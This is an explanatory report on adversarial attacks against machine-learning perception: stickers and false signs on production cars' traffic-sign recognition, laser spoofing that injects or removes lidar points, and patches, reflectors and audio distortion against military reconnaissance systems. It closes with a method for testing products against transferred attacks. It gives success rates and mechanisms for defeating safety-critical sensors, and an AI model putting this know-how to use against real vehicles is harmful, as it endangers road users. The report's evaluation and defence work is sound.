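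Keeping a detected sign in memory when it is out of view makes sense for drivers. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and the cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign. A car that discarded the sign whenever a lorry blocked the view would be less useful.

It also means that an attack meant to hide a sign must work every time the car could detect it, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

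Suppose a car has ten independent opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches. If stickers hide the sign with a probability of 90% at each opportunity, they hide it for the whole approach with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign succeeds more often, even if it fools the detector with a probability of only 10% at each opportunity, because a single detection is enough to put it on the display. The probability of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

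Treating the outcomes as independent is a simplification, because two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so an attack that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the next. If all ten outcomes were always the same, the stickers would hide the sign in 90% of passes and the false sign would appear in 10%. Results in real cars presumably lie between those figures and the ones that assume independence.

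The same asymmetry applies to defences. A defence against hidden signs only has to restore the sign once during the approach, but a defence against false signs has to work every time.

#### How much memory explains

Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures. All six attacks failed on the car without memory, which recognised only stop signs, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. Wang and colleagues therefore describe memory as one potential major factor.

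The slow driving may also have made it unusually hard to hide a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and about four at the higher. Stickers that block each chance 90% of the time would then hide the sign in about 10% of slow passes and 66% of faster ones, again assuming independence. The 28 failures may therefore overstate how well these cars would resist the same stickers on an ordinary road.

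### Re-evaluating the attacks over a whole approach

Earlier studies mostly averaged an attack's success over all video frames. If an attack hides a sign from the detector for only half the approach, this average is 50%, but a car that stores the signs it detects will always display the sign.

Wang and colleagues propose two measures that take memory into account. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the attack's success rate in each, writing hᵢ for hiding a sign and aᵢ for making one appear. The number of opportunities to store a sign is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the detector normally starts to recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store the sign. The success rates for the whole approach are then

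SysHA = h₁^(m/n) × h₂^(m/n) × … × hₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) × (1 − a₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − aₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the chance of hiding the sign at every opportunity, and SysAA is the chance of making a false sign appear at least once. Both are calculated by multiplying probabilities, which assumes the opportunities are independent, as in the example with ten opportunities. When the two attacks have equal success rates in every stretch, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds every time has also succeeded at least once. With five opportunities and a 50% success rate at each, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA about 97%.

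Wang and colleagues tested RP2 white-box, on the detector it was made for. In six stretches of five metres, starting nearest the sign, it hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, an average of 56.8%. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign has one opportunity to do so in each stretch. The attack must therefore hide the sign in all six. Multiplying the rates gives a success rate of about 0.65%, mainly because the attack often fails in the three stretches nearest the sign.

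If the car needed a full second, it would have three opportunities, each covering two stretches. Averaging the rates within each pair, as the researchers do, and multiplying those averages gives about 11.5%. This result depends heavily on t. The parking experiment showed only that t is at most one second, so Wang and colleagues average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

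| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, whole approach | Transferred, average over frames | Transferred, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The success rates of two of the three attacks fell to 6.6% or less even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, while SIB kept about half of its success. Attacks transferred to six other detectors had an average success rate of 12.6%. This is much closer than the published 51.6% to the 6.67% on the cars, but it is still an estimate from academic detectors with an assumed memory.

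Oddly, RP2 and FTE did better over a whole approach on unfamiliar detectors than on the ones they were designed against, possibly because the transfer figures are averages over six detectors. An attack that fooled one detector at every distance and failed on the other five would average 17%. That would resemble the pattern on the cars, where most resisted every attack and one failed completely.

SIB can create false signs as well as hide real ones, and the new measures reverse which of the two succeeds more often. Averaged over frames in the white-box test, hiding a sign succeeded about three times as often as creating one. Over a whole approach, creating a sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding one 45.1%. For transferred attacks, the rates were 64.2% for creating a sign and 12.4% for hiding one.

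Memory also gives someone planting false signs less to gain from refining them. One design that makes a false sign work over a wider range of distances raised RP2's average success rate across frames by 22 percentage points, but its success rate over a whole approach was already 98.2% and rose only to 100%.

### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on their cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on production cars from two leading brands, which they also leave unnamed. They used an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or street art but are detected as traffic signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such a picture contained a real sign.

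The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a children's crossing for the other. The researchers drove past each picture ten times, with the picture in front of the car or off to the side, while a passenger watched the displays. After each drive they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives.

This result matches the prediction from the memory calculation but does not test it directly, because the cars, signs and attack quality all differed from those in the earlier study. Neither team tried both goals on the same production car.

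The attack also transferred unusually well between detectors. Ma and colleagues prepared it on YOLO v5 and tested it on eight detectors in digital scenes, where it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. It did no better on YOLO v5 than on most of the others. By comparison, SIB's false stop sign succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was prepared on, but less than 7% of the time on six of the other seven.

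Much of the research still does not test attacks on actual cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests a new sticker attack on four academic classifiers, using signs printed on A4 paper. Such a test can show that an attack still works when the sign is printed and photographed at different distances and angles, but it leaves out the car's own detector and memory.

### From the display to the brakes

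All these results on production cars concern what the car displayed. If the car only informs the driver, an attack that hides a speed limit from the car may do little harm, since the driver can still read the sign. Wang and colleagues note that some cars, including Teslas, can react to signs automatically, and in those cars an error could affect driving directly.

Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation, where their false stop sign made a car stop in all ten trials, while SIB and two versions of another attack never did. The detector did recognise SIB's sign, but only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. Ma and colleagues' sign worked from about 30 metres.

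A single detection may therefore put a false sign on the display without stopping the car. An attack's success rate on the display can't be used as its success rate on driving, even when the attack targets the same detector.

Researchers can measure the driving response on a production car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests of a Tesla Model 3 fitted with precise positioning equipment, on a closed track with a dummy vehicle on a moving platform. The researchers recorded each scenario from its start until the car stopped. The tests involved no attack, but a similar set-up could show whether a false sign makes a real car brake.

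### How laser sensors measure distance

Some vehicles also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and is standard on robotaxis. The sensor fires a pulse in a known direction, times the echo and calculates the distance as cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between pulse and echo. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional set of points, called a point cloud, in which a learned model detects cars and pedestrians.

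An attacker can corrupt these measurements by shining a laser at the sensor. An injection attack adds points so that the model detects an object that isn't there, and a removal attack displaces the points on a real object so that the model misses it. Neither necessarily requires a surrogate model, because the attacker changes the sensor's measurements before any model processes them. The attack's effect on the sensor is what has to transfer to another system.

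Whether attacks on one laser sensor work on another had received little attention, because most earlier studies used the same sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) covered nine sensors, three from the first generation and six from a newer one released between 2019 and 2021.

Five of the newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses. To create a false car, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire, so that each false echo arrives at a chosen moment after the pulse. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, and points with errors that large no longer form the shape of a car.

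The remaining newer sensor, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends pulses in pairs and apparently accepts an echo only if the gap between the two pulses is right. The researchers inferred this from measurements because the maker doesn't document it. Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another.

### Injecting false objects

Sato and colleagues used better equipment than earlier teams and could add more than 6,000 points, in a shape of their choice, to the measurements of the VLP-16 laser sensor. A nearby car produces only about 2,000 points, so they could imitate a car directly, without looking for a weakness in the model.

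Of the seven sensors tested for injection, only the VLP-16 let an attacker fully control the false shape. Randomised timing and fingerprinting prevented this on the five newer sensors. Velodyne's VLP-32c, which is first-generation like the VLP-16, prevented it by firing two lasers at once, so an attacker can't answer each separately. Earlier research that assumed full control therefore relied on a property of one old product.

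Attackers could still add points to the newer sensors' data, but the points were scattered. To test whether scattered points would fool a model, the researchers simulated the errors and ran several detectors on the results. The table shows how often one detector design, PointPillars, reported a car that wasn't there after training on different data. The last column averages over five levels of timing randomisation taken from the real sensors.

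| Training data | Precise injection | With randomised timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The sensor's protection thus depended on how the maker had trained the detection model. Randomised timing stopped most false cars when the model was trained on Waymo's or Apollo's data, but none when it was trained on nuScenes. Detectors trained on the nuScenes and Lyft data could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helped them detect cars mostly hidden behind others but also made them easy to deceive. The same sensitivity made them more robust against removal attacks, so choosing training data to reduce one weakness increases the other.

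The simulation may overstate the benefit of randomised timing. The paper's distance formula gives a typical error of 0.75 metres for the timing listed for the Helios sensor, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. It also used about twice the formula's values for the other four sensors.

Fingerprinting did little to prevent false cars. About 100 false points still matched the XT32's pattern by chance, and keeping only 100 points of a false car reduced the detectors' error rate by 3% on average.

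### Removing real objects

The most effective removal attack on older sensors also depended on predicting their pulses, so it didn't work on the newer ones. Sato and colleagues therefore developed a removal attack that overwhelms the sensor with pulses without needing to predict anything. It scatters the points on real objects to random distances.

This attack remained effective on most newer sensors. It displaced about 80% of points on Livox's Horizon and 91% on Intel's L515 within the affected area. In a physical test with Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, it made five parked cars disappear from the detector's output for more than ten seconds. Ouster's OS1-32 lost only 28 points, but mainly because the researchers had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength. A better-equipped attacker could overcome this.

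The XT32 resisted much better, losing 113 points, about 2% of those in the affected area. Fingerprinting therefore protected well against removal but poorly against injection, because a hundred false points may be enough for a sensitive detector to report a car, while displacing a hundred points from a real car leaves most of its points in place.

To see how removal would affect driving, the researchers simulated a car running Apollo as it approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. The attack began at different distances from the obstacle, with ten trials for each. When it began 18 metres or more away, cars with the VLP-16, VLP-32c or Helios sensor crashed every time. Cars with the XT32 never crashed, although removal had fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases in separate tests. Sato and colleagues think that the driving software's object tracking made up for the missed detections. As with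 traffic signs, hiding the object from the detector only some of the time was not enough to hide it from the whole system.

### An attack built for the newer sensors

A later attack overcame the protection from fingerprinting. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in 2025) describes an adaptive removal attack that uses partial knowledge of how the sensor scans. On three commercial sensors, it removed at least 96% of the points within the area under attack, even where the sensor used fingerprinting.

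The team also tested the attacks on moving vehicles. Earlier physical studies had done this only at 5 km/h or less, except for one in which attacker and target travelled side by side. The team's equipment could track a vehicle at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The removal attack that had worked on sensors with randomised timing succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as its braking distance. The adaptive attack succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away.

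They then attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it drove into a mock-up of a parked car. This is stronger evidence about driving than the sign tests provide, because a physical vehicle responded to the attack. But it was a research vehicle, and a production car may brake because another sensor detects the obstacle. The 2023 tests also did not cover sensors that use a 1,550-nanometre wavelength or the proprietary sensors on Waymo's robotaxis.

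Fingerprinting would be harder to defeat with a more complex code, but that requires more pulses for each measurement, which shortens the sensor's range, at least at the wavelengths tested. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so with N pulses each can have only 1/N of the power, and the range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was. Using four pulses instead of one would halve it. Stronger timing randomisation doesn't reduce the range in this way, and the 2023 study recommends it for all future lidars.

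*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still counts flooding the sensor with pulses among the most effective attacks and argues that existing countermeasures are insufficient. Once the sensor has converted its signal into points, false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so software that receives only the points has little basis for removing them. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the fuller signal that the sensor records before this conversion. A carmaker that buys a finished sensor may not have access to this signal, and would then depend on the supplier for such a defence.

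Attackers can also target a vehicle's use of lidar for positioning. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shows that false points can disturb this matching even in cities and indoor spaces, where the many real features had often defeated earlier attacks. The paper's defence compares the lidar position with one calculated from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser can't affect. It detected the attacks and reduced the position error using only sensors commonly found on such vehicles.

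## Military reconnaissance imagery

An attack on a military reconnaissance system may have to fool a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once, and from much further away than a sticker on a road sign has to work. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied such attacks for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that attempts to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They based this mainly on the difficulty of getting an attack in front of the sensors and on the use of several sensors together. Their experiments give little reason to think that attacks fail to transfer.

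### The scenario

In the scenario, the US side, called Blue, is looking for a valuable asset that its enemy, Red, wants to keep hidden. Blue collects far more aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted signals than its analysts could examine, so machine-learning components search each kind of data and a fusion system combines their findings. Because people review only what the software reports, Red succeeds if the software reports nothing.

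Zhang and colleagues assume that Red has to attack physically, by changing what the sensors record, because someone who could edit the pictures inside Blue's network could do more destructive things there. This assumption excludes attacks that alter a digital file, which are the kind most research on transfer examines.

### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 pictures to measure how much secrecy protects Blue. It labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with a simple one-step method under five assumptions about Red's knowledge. Red had to train a surrogate model in all but the first case.

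| What Red knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the classifier was nearly useless in every case. Hiding the weights from the attacker reduced the damage by two percentage points, and hiding everything about the model reduced it by ten. An attacker who knew nothing about the model therefore still did 85% as much damage as one who knew everything (55 points against 65).

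The researchers also repeated the last test with Red's surrogate trained on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate a different sensor or resolution. Blue's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%, so the difference in data weakened the attack by only two more percentage points.

Secrecy and different data therefore gave Blue little protection in this experiment, but they might protect a real system more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red could train a surrogate very similar to Blue's model. Red's wrong guess about the architecture may also have been nearly right. The report describes the guess as 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but a note calls Blue's model a three-layer network, so the numbers may refer to the width of the layers. The report also doesn't give the size of the alterations or test random noise of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the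 fall in accuracy came from degrading the pictures.

The report nevertheless advises the Department of Defense to protect its model parameters and training data. It adds in a note that the department should weigh the cost of doing so, since knowing these details gave Red only a minor advantage in the experiment.

Two other defences had serious drawbacks. Blue could split its training data, train a separate model on each part and replace the model in use if Red stole it. With three models, each was trained on less data, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Blue could also scramble the pixels in a secret way before passing them to the model. This made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

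### When the training data differ more

Training data mattered much more in a later experiment with synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. It works at night and in bad weather, but its pictures are hard for people to interpret, which makes automatic recognition attractive.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, trained eleven classifiers on real radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. They then compared two surrogate models of the same design, one trained on the real pictures and the other on computer simulations of the same vehicles. The attacks were digital and could change each pixel by about 6% of its range.

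The best attack from the surrogate trained on real pictures succeeded 80% of the time on average across the eleven targets, compared with 43% for the best attack from the surrogate trained on simulations. With simulated training images, each of the six attack methods lost between 41% and 52% of its success rate. The averages for real pictures seem to include the surrogate's attack on itself, but this could have raised them by only about five percentage points.

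A blurred photograph is still a photograph of the same kind of object, whereas a simulated radar picture differs from a real one in many ways. The attacker in the radar experiment also had to calculate each alteration on a simulated picture and then apply it to a real one, which made the task harder. These results are stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' own experiment for their advice to protect training data.

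But Red can run such simulations without access to Blue's pictures. The side that owns a vehicle knows its shape, and Peng and colleagues note that it may be able to work out the radar's frequency and viewing angle from intelligence and received signals. They also found a way to improve the simulation-trained surrogate without real pictures.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches could hide a vehicle from three detectors in aerial imagery. A drone filmed a Jeep in the high desert, with and without patches, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, so they tested whether the attack works when physically printed, not whether it transfers to other systems.

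When the researchers added the patches digitally to existing pictures, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the patches confused the detectors from a height of about 100 feet, where the software reported the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. The researchers infer that hiding something from a distant reconnaissance aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields, which would be useless for a moving vehicle.

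The limit of 100 feet applies only to that camera and those patches. A camera with a longer lens would record the same pattern from further away. More generally, a detector can recognise a vehicle in a picture too coarse to show the details of a patch. However, the desert was also difficult for the detectors. Two had been trained on pictures of towns, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The report gives no success rates for the field test.

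Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find it every 3.3 seconds on average, which might be enough to track it. As with road signs, though, errors in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, so the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

Patches have since worked from greater heights. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars from about 40 and 60 metres, above RAND's limit of about 30. They also had full knowledge of the detector, which its makers had trained on everyday pictures and then fine-tuned on overhead views of cars. On a side street, a patch about a metre wide on a car's roof reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park,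 filmed from about 60 metres, the patch reduced it to between 21% and 75%.

Part of this effect may come from covering the roof, because random patterns also lowered the detector's confidence in digital tests. Lower confidence doesn't always mean the detector misses the car. But the study supports RAND's warning about relying on digital results, because patches laid around the car worked best in digital pictures, while patches on the roof worked best in the field.

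#### Transfer between aerial detectors

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on unfamiliar detectors, which neither of those field studies did. It used four detectors for drone pictures, with both ordinary and infrared images. Patches added digitally removed between 57.5% and 70.4% of normal detections when the attacker knew the detector, and between 45.2% and 57.4% when the patch was made for one of the other detectors. A transferred patch achieved roughly 65% to 87% of the effect of a direct attack on the same target. Random patches removed no more than about 11% of detections.

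The conditions favoured transfer, because three of the four detectors belonged to the same family and all four had been fine-tuned on the same drone pictures. Even so, the owner of such a system would be unwise to rely on attacks failing to transfer.

In physical tests, Long and colleagues' 1.2-metre-wide patches worked at distances of about 10 to 100 metres and failed beyond that. This supports RAND's argument that distance limits patches, though the limit was about three times as far away as RAND's. The result also weakens one of RAND's proposed defences. Zhang and colleagues recommend running several models, each suited to a different image scale, because a patch is very unlikely to fool them all. Long and colleagues designed their patches using vehicles of many sizes, and each patch worked over at least a fourfold range of distances, but they didn't test the patches against several models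 at once.

### Reflectors in radar images

Red can't fool radar with a printed pattern, because radar doesn't record colour. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that return radar pulses strongly and appear in the picture as bright spots. They added the simulated reflectors to real vehicle images pasted onto larger radar scenes, and measured the detector's mean average precision, a score for how well it finds vehicles and identifies their types.

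Placing a reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the score from 57% to 32%, but scattering reflectors at random over the scene left it at 57%. Retraining the detector on pictures that included centred reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The researchers argue that reflectors are also a poor way to hide something because bright spots attract attention and could prompt Blue to send a camera.

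Retraining is a convincing answer to an attack that Blue has discovered, but an attack that hides an asset is hard for Blue to notice, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test whether the retrained detector could handle reflectors in other positions.

They conclude that AI doesn't seem to make radar systems more vulnerable in practice, because methods such as transmitting false signals could deceive people as well as software. A later simulation suggests otherwise. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to place four reflectors on or near a vehicle, without assuming that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. The classifier named the wrong vehicle type 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 7.4% for random placement that covered the same range of directions. The reflectors' bright spots alone therefore can't explain the errors,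 and the learned component must have a weakness of its own. This weakness may come partly from how classifiers use the background. A separate team, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), reports in *SRAW-Attack* that radar classifiers tend to rely on it too much.

In the simulation, attacks transferred unevenly between models. Reflector positions prepared on one small radar classifier fooled another model 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled the original classifier. Most positions prepared on other models lost much of their effect when transferred, and one target model resisted best whichever model the attacker had used to prepare them.

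The practical threat is still uncertain. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system. Their simulation left out shadows and repeated reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors, and the reflectors' positions stop being optimal if the vehicle moves relative to them. The attack could also make a classifier report the wrong vehicle type without hiding that a vehicle is there.

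### Altered voices and radar signals

For intercepted signals, the RAND report covers only voice communications. A public model identified the speaker correctly in 82% of Mandarin recordings. An adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple distortion works better than an adversarial attack, even when the attacker knows everything about the model.

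That comparison puts the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because the researchers had prepared the altered recordings against a model that transcribes speech and then tested them on one that identifies speakers. The fall of 12 points therefore measures transfer to another task, not the effect of full knowledge. This is the only part of the report where weak transfer helps to support the conclusion of low risk.

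The researchers also sent recordings over a radio link, but noise made even the unaltered ones impossible to transcribe automatically, so the test is weak evidence about the attack. They are more cautious about speech than their overall conclusion suggests. They cite an attack on speaker recognition that transferred between models 34% to 68% of the time and worked through the air 70% to 100% of the time in laboratory tests, and they think such attacks may be approaching practical use.

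They left out electronic signals such as radar emissions, where later work has found strong transfer. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 76.85% on unfamiliar models in a test with nine radar-signal models of different designs. Attacks borrowed from image research did less well on these signals.

### Fooling several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues' other main argument is that Red would have to deceive every sensor. A printed patch over an asset wouldn't fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio messages. This is plausible, but they discuss an accident instead of testing it.

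In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, and nobody was attacking it. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. They recommend that a fusion system keep following an object even when its classification changes. The case supports that advice and is evidence that several sensors can fail together, but it doesn't show that combining them stops an attack.

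The report also states that adversarial attacks are limited to one type of sensor, which was already doubtful when the report appeared. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack in which one physical object deceived systems that combined a camera with lidar, and a 2024 study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together.

Research on detectors that combine ordinary and infrared cameras supports RAND's reasoning only for attacks designed for one sensor. Long and colleagues' patch removed 41% of one detector's detections in ordinary images and 21% in infrared when they left out the step that predicts how the patch will look in infrared. With that step, it removed 69% and 74%. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) also say in *MEC-Patch* that single-sensor attacks work poorly against detectors that combine sensors, but in simulation their own patch deceived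 detectors that used both kinds of image.

Fusion can even introduce a new vulnerability. To combine two images, a detector has to match the same object in both, and the attack in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) disrupts that matching.

Ordinary and infrared cameras both record an object's surface, so one patch can affect both. Aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted messages have much less in common, and none of these later studies attacks all three together. RAND's judgement is therefore still reasonable for a distant aircraft if Blue can check its reports against very different sources. The judgement is much weaker for a low-flying drone with an ordinary and an infrared camera, because patches of practical size can work at that range and may transfer between detectors.

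### Decoys

Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide an asset. Because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, they left out decoys, which make the software report things that aren't there. This omission matters because a fusion rule that makes assets harder to hide can make decoys easier to use.

Suppose that three sensors make independent errors, and that Red can hide an asset from each sensor 50% of the time and make each report an asset that isn't there 10% of the time.

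| Blue investigates when | Red hides the asset | Red's decoy gets through |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor reports something | 12.5% | 27.1% |
| at least two sensors agree | 50.0% | 2.8% |

The first rule, under which detection by any one sensor is enough, favours decoys for the same reason as a car's memory for signs. A decoy has to fool only one of the three sensors (1 − 0.9³, or about 27%), while hiding has to work on all three (0.5³, or 12.5%). Requiring two sensors to agree cuts a decoy's chance of success to about 3% but raises the chance of hiding successfully to 50%.

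In RAND's scenario, Blue's analysts review every detection, so a decoy takes up their time even if they recognise it. Zhang and colleagues note that decoys would also give Blue examples for retraining its models. Until Blue retrains them, enough false alarms could overwhelm the analysts or force Blue to ignore the system, and a correct report of the real asset might then go unread.

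## How to test a learned component for transferred attacks

A company can test whether its product shares weaknesses with public models by preparing attacks on those models and trying them on the product. An attack that works on both reveals a shared weakness. If every attack fails, the product may be robust, or the test may have been too weak or too small to find the weakness.

### What a failed attack shows

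A failure shows only that one attack, prepared on one surrogate, didn't work on one version of the target under the test conditions. The surrogate may have been too unlike the target, or the attack may have been faulty to begin with. In a physical test, the camera may not have recorded the pattern clearly enough for any model to react to it. The learned component may also have made the intended error, which the surrounding logic then corrected.

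A few measurements can separate these explanations. Testers can run the attack on the surrogate model used to create it, to confirm that it works there. They can then record the physical version with the product's sensor and give that recording to the surrogate. If the surrogate reads it correctly, the alteration probably didn't survive the sensor. Logging the learned component's output shows whether the surrounding logic stopped an error. Trials with unaltered inputs, and with random alterations of the same size, show how often the product fails without an attack.

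The researchers who tested four production cars checked their attacks on academic detectors and also checked how the cars responded to signs without stickers. But they couldn't see the output of the detectors inside the cars, so they couldn't tell at which stage the unsuccessful attacks had failed.

One repeatable success proves that a weakness exists, but even many failures don't prove that there is none, because the same attack may still work when prepared on a different surrogate. This happened with one of the cars.

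### How much a small test can rule out

The car tests produced 2 successes in 30 combinations, or 6.67%. If the trials are independent and all have the same probability of success, the exact 95% confidence interval for that probability is 0.8% to 22.1%. The lower limit is the probability at which two or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which two or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

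Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate could still be substantial. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
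| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even 1% may be too high for a product that accepts unlimited uploads.

The trials on the cars were not independent, though. The 30 combinations came from only four cars, and both successes were on the same car's reading of stop signs. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, so they could have reported 6 successes in 90 drives. That would have narrowed the interval to between 2.5% and 14%, but the extra drives mostly repeated the result of the first.

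Estimating the share of car models with such a weakness requires counting cars instead. One of the four cars was vulnerable to at least one attack, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 81% for that share. This interval assumes that the four cars were a random sample of the market, but the researchers used cars they could borrow or rent.

If a maker tests a single product against 300 versions of one sticker, the versions are likely to succeed or fail together, so they are not 300 independent trials. A useful test report therefore gives the number of different attacks, surrogates, products and test conditions as well as the total number of trials.

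### A test sequence

The cases suggest six steps for a maker or an independent tester with the maker's cooperation.

1. Record what the system shares with public models. This includes the base model and its version, the architecture, any public training data, the input processing and any public filters. Without this record, testers can't choose the most relevant surrogates. A carmaker that buys a finished camera unit may have to get the information from its supplier.

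2. Attack from the public base model. An attacker needs only a download for this, and it was enough to make fine-tuned speech recognisers fail badly. NIST likewise describes language models with public weights as a feasible route to attacks on closed systems. If the product has no public base, the closest public model for the same task can take its place.

3. Attack from increasingly similar surrogates. Testers could begin with a public model of a different design, continue with a copy fine-tuned from the same base on public data, and finish with one trained on the product's own data. The changes in the success rate show how much each secret protects the product. If the rate rises sharply only when the surrogate learns from private data, that data is worth guarding. If the most distant surrogate already fools the product, secrecy adds little.

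4. Run a white-box test as a stress case. NIST gives testing against worst-case attackers as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. The result also supplies the denominator for the ratio of transferred to direct damage. And it checks the test itself, because an attacker with full access should usually do at least as well as one with a surrogate. If the white-box attack does worse, the testers have probably set it up badly.

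5. Measure what the whole system does. A wrong label may change only a display, or it may stop a car. Testers can study this even without a working attack, by replacing the component's output with a wrong one and observing whether the rest of the system copes.

6. Repeat the tests after every change of model, sensor or surrounding logic. NIST points out that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, and that new attacks or improved capabilities can change the result. A seemingly minor change can matter too, as with the exception for a video game that opened a bypass in an antivirus program.

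Preparing a model for a small device also counts as a change. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, explains that makers often quantise models for such devices, storing their weights with less precision. NIST warns that quantised models inherit the original's vulnerabilities and can have additional ones. Testing the full-precision model in the laboratory is therefore no substitute for testing the version customers receive.

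#### Combining results from several surrogates

Testers who use several surrogates have to decide how to combine the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of failed defences, recommends counting the most successful attack on each image instead of averaging success rates across attacks. Suppose attacks from one surrogate fool a product on 40 of 100 images, and attacks from another fool it on 40 different ones. The average success rate is 40%, but the product is vulnerable on 80% of the images.

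The 80% success rate applies to an attacker who can try both versions. An attacker with one attempt may not know which version to use and would succeed about 40% of the time.

#### Which steps are established

Researchers and official bodies recommend white-box tests, tests of complete systems and repeated evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that any proposal for a defence must include an attempted adaptive attack, and that changing the defence requires a new attempt.

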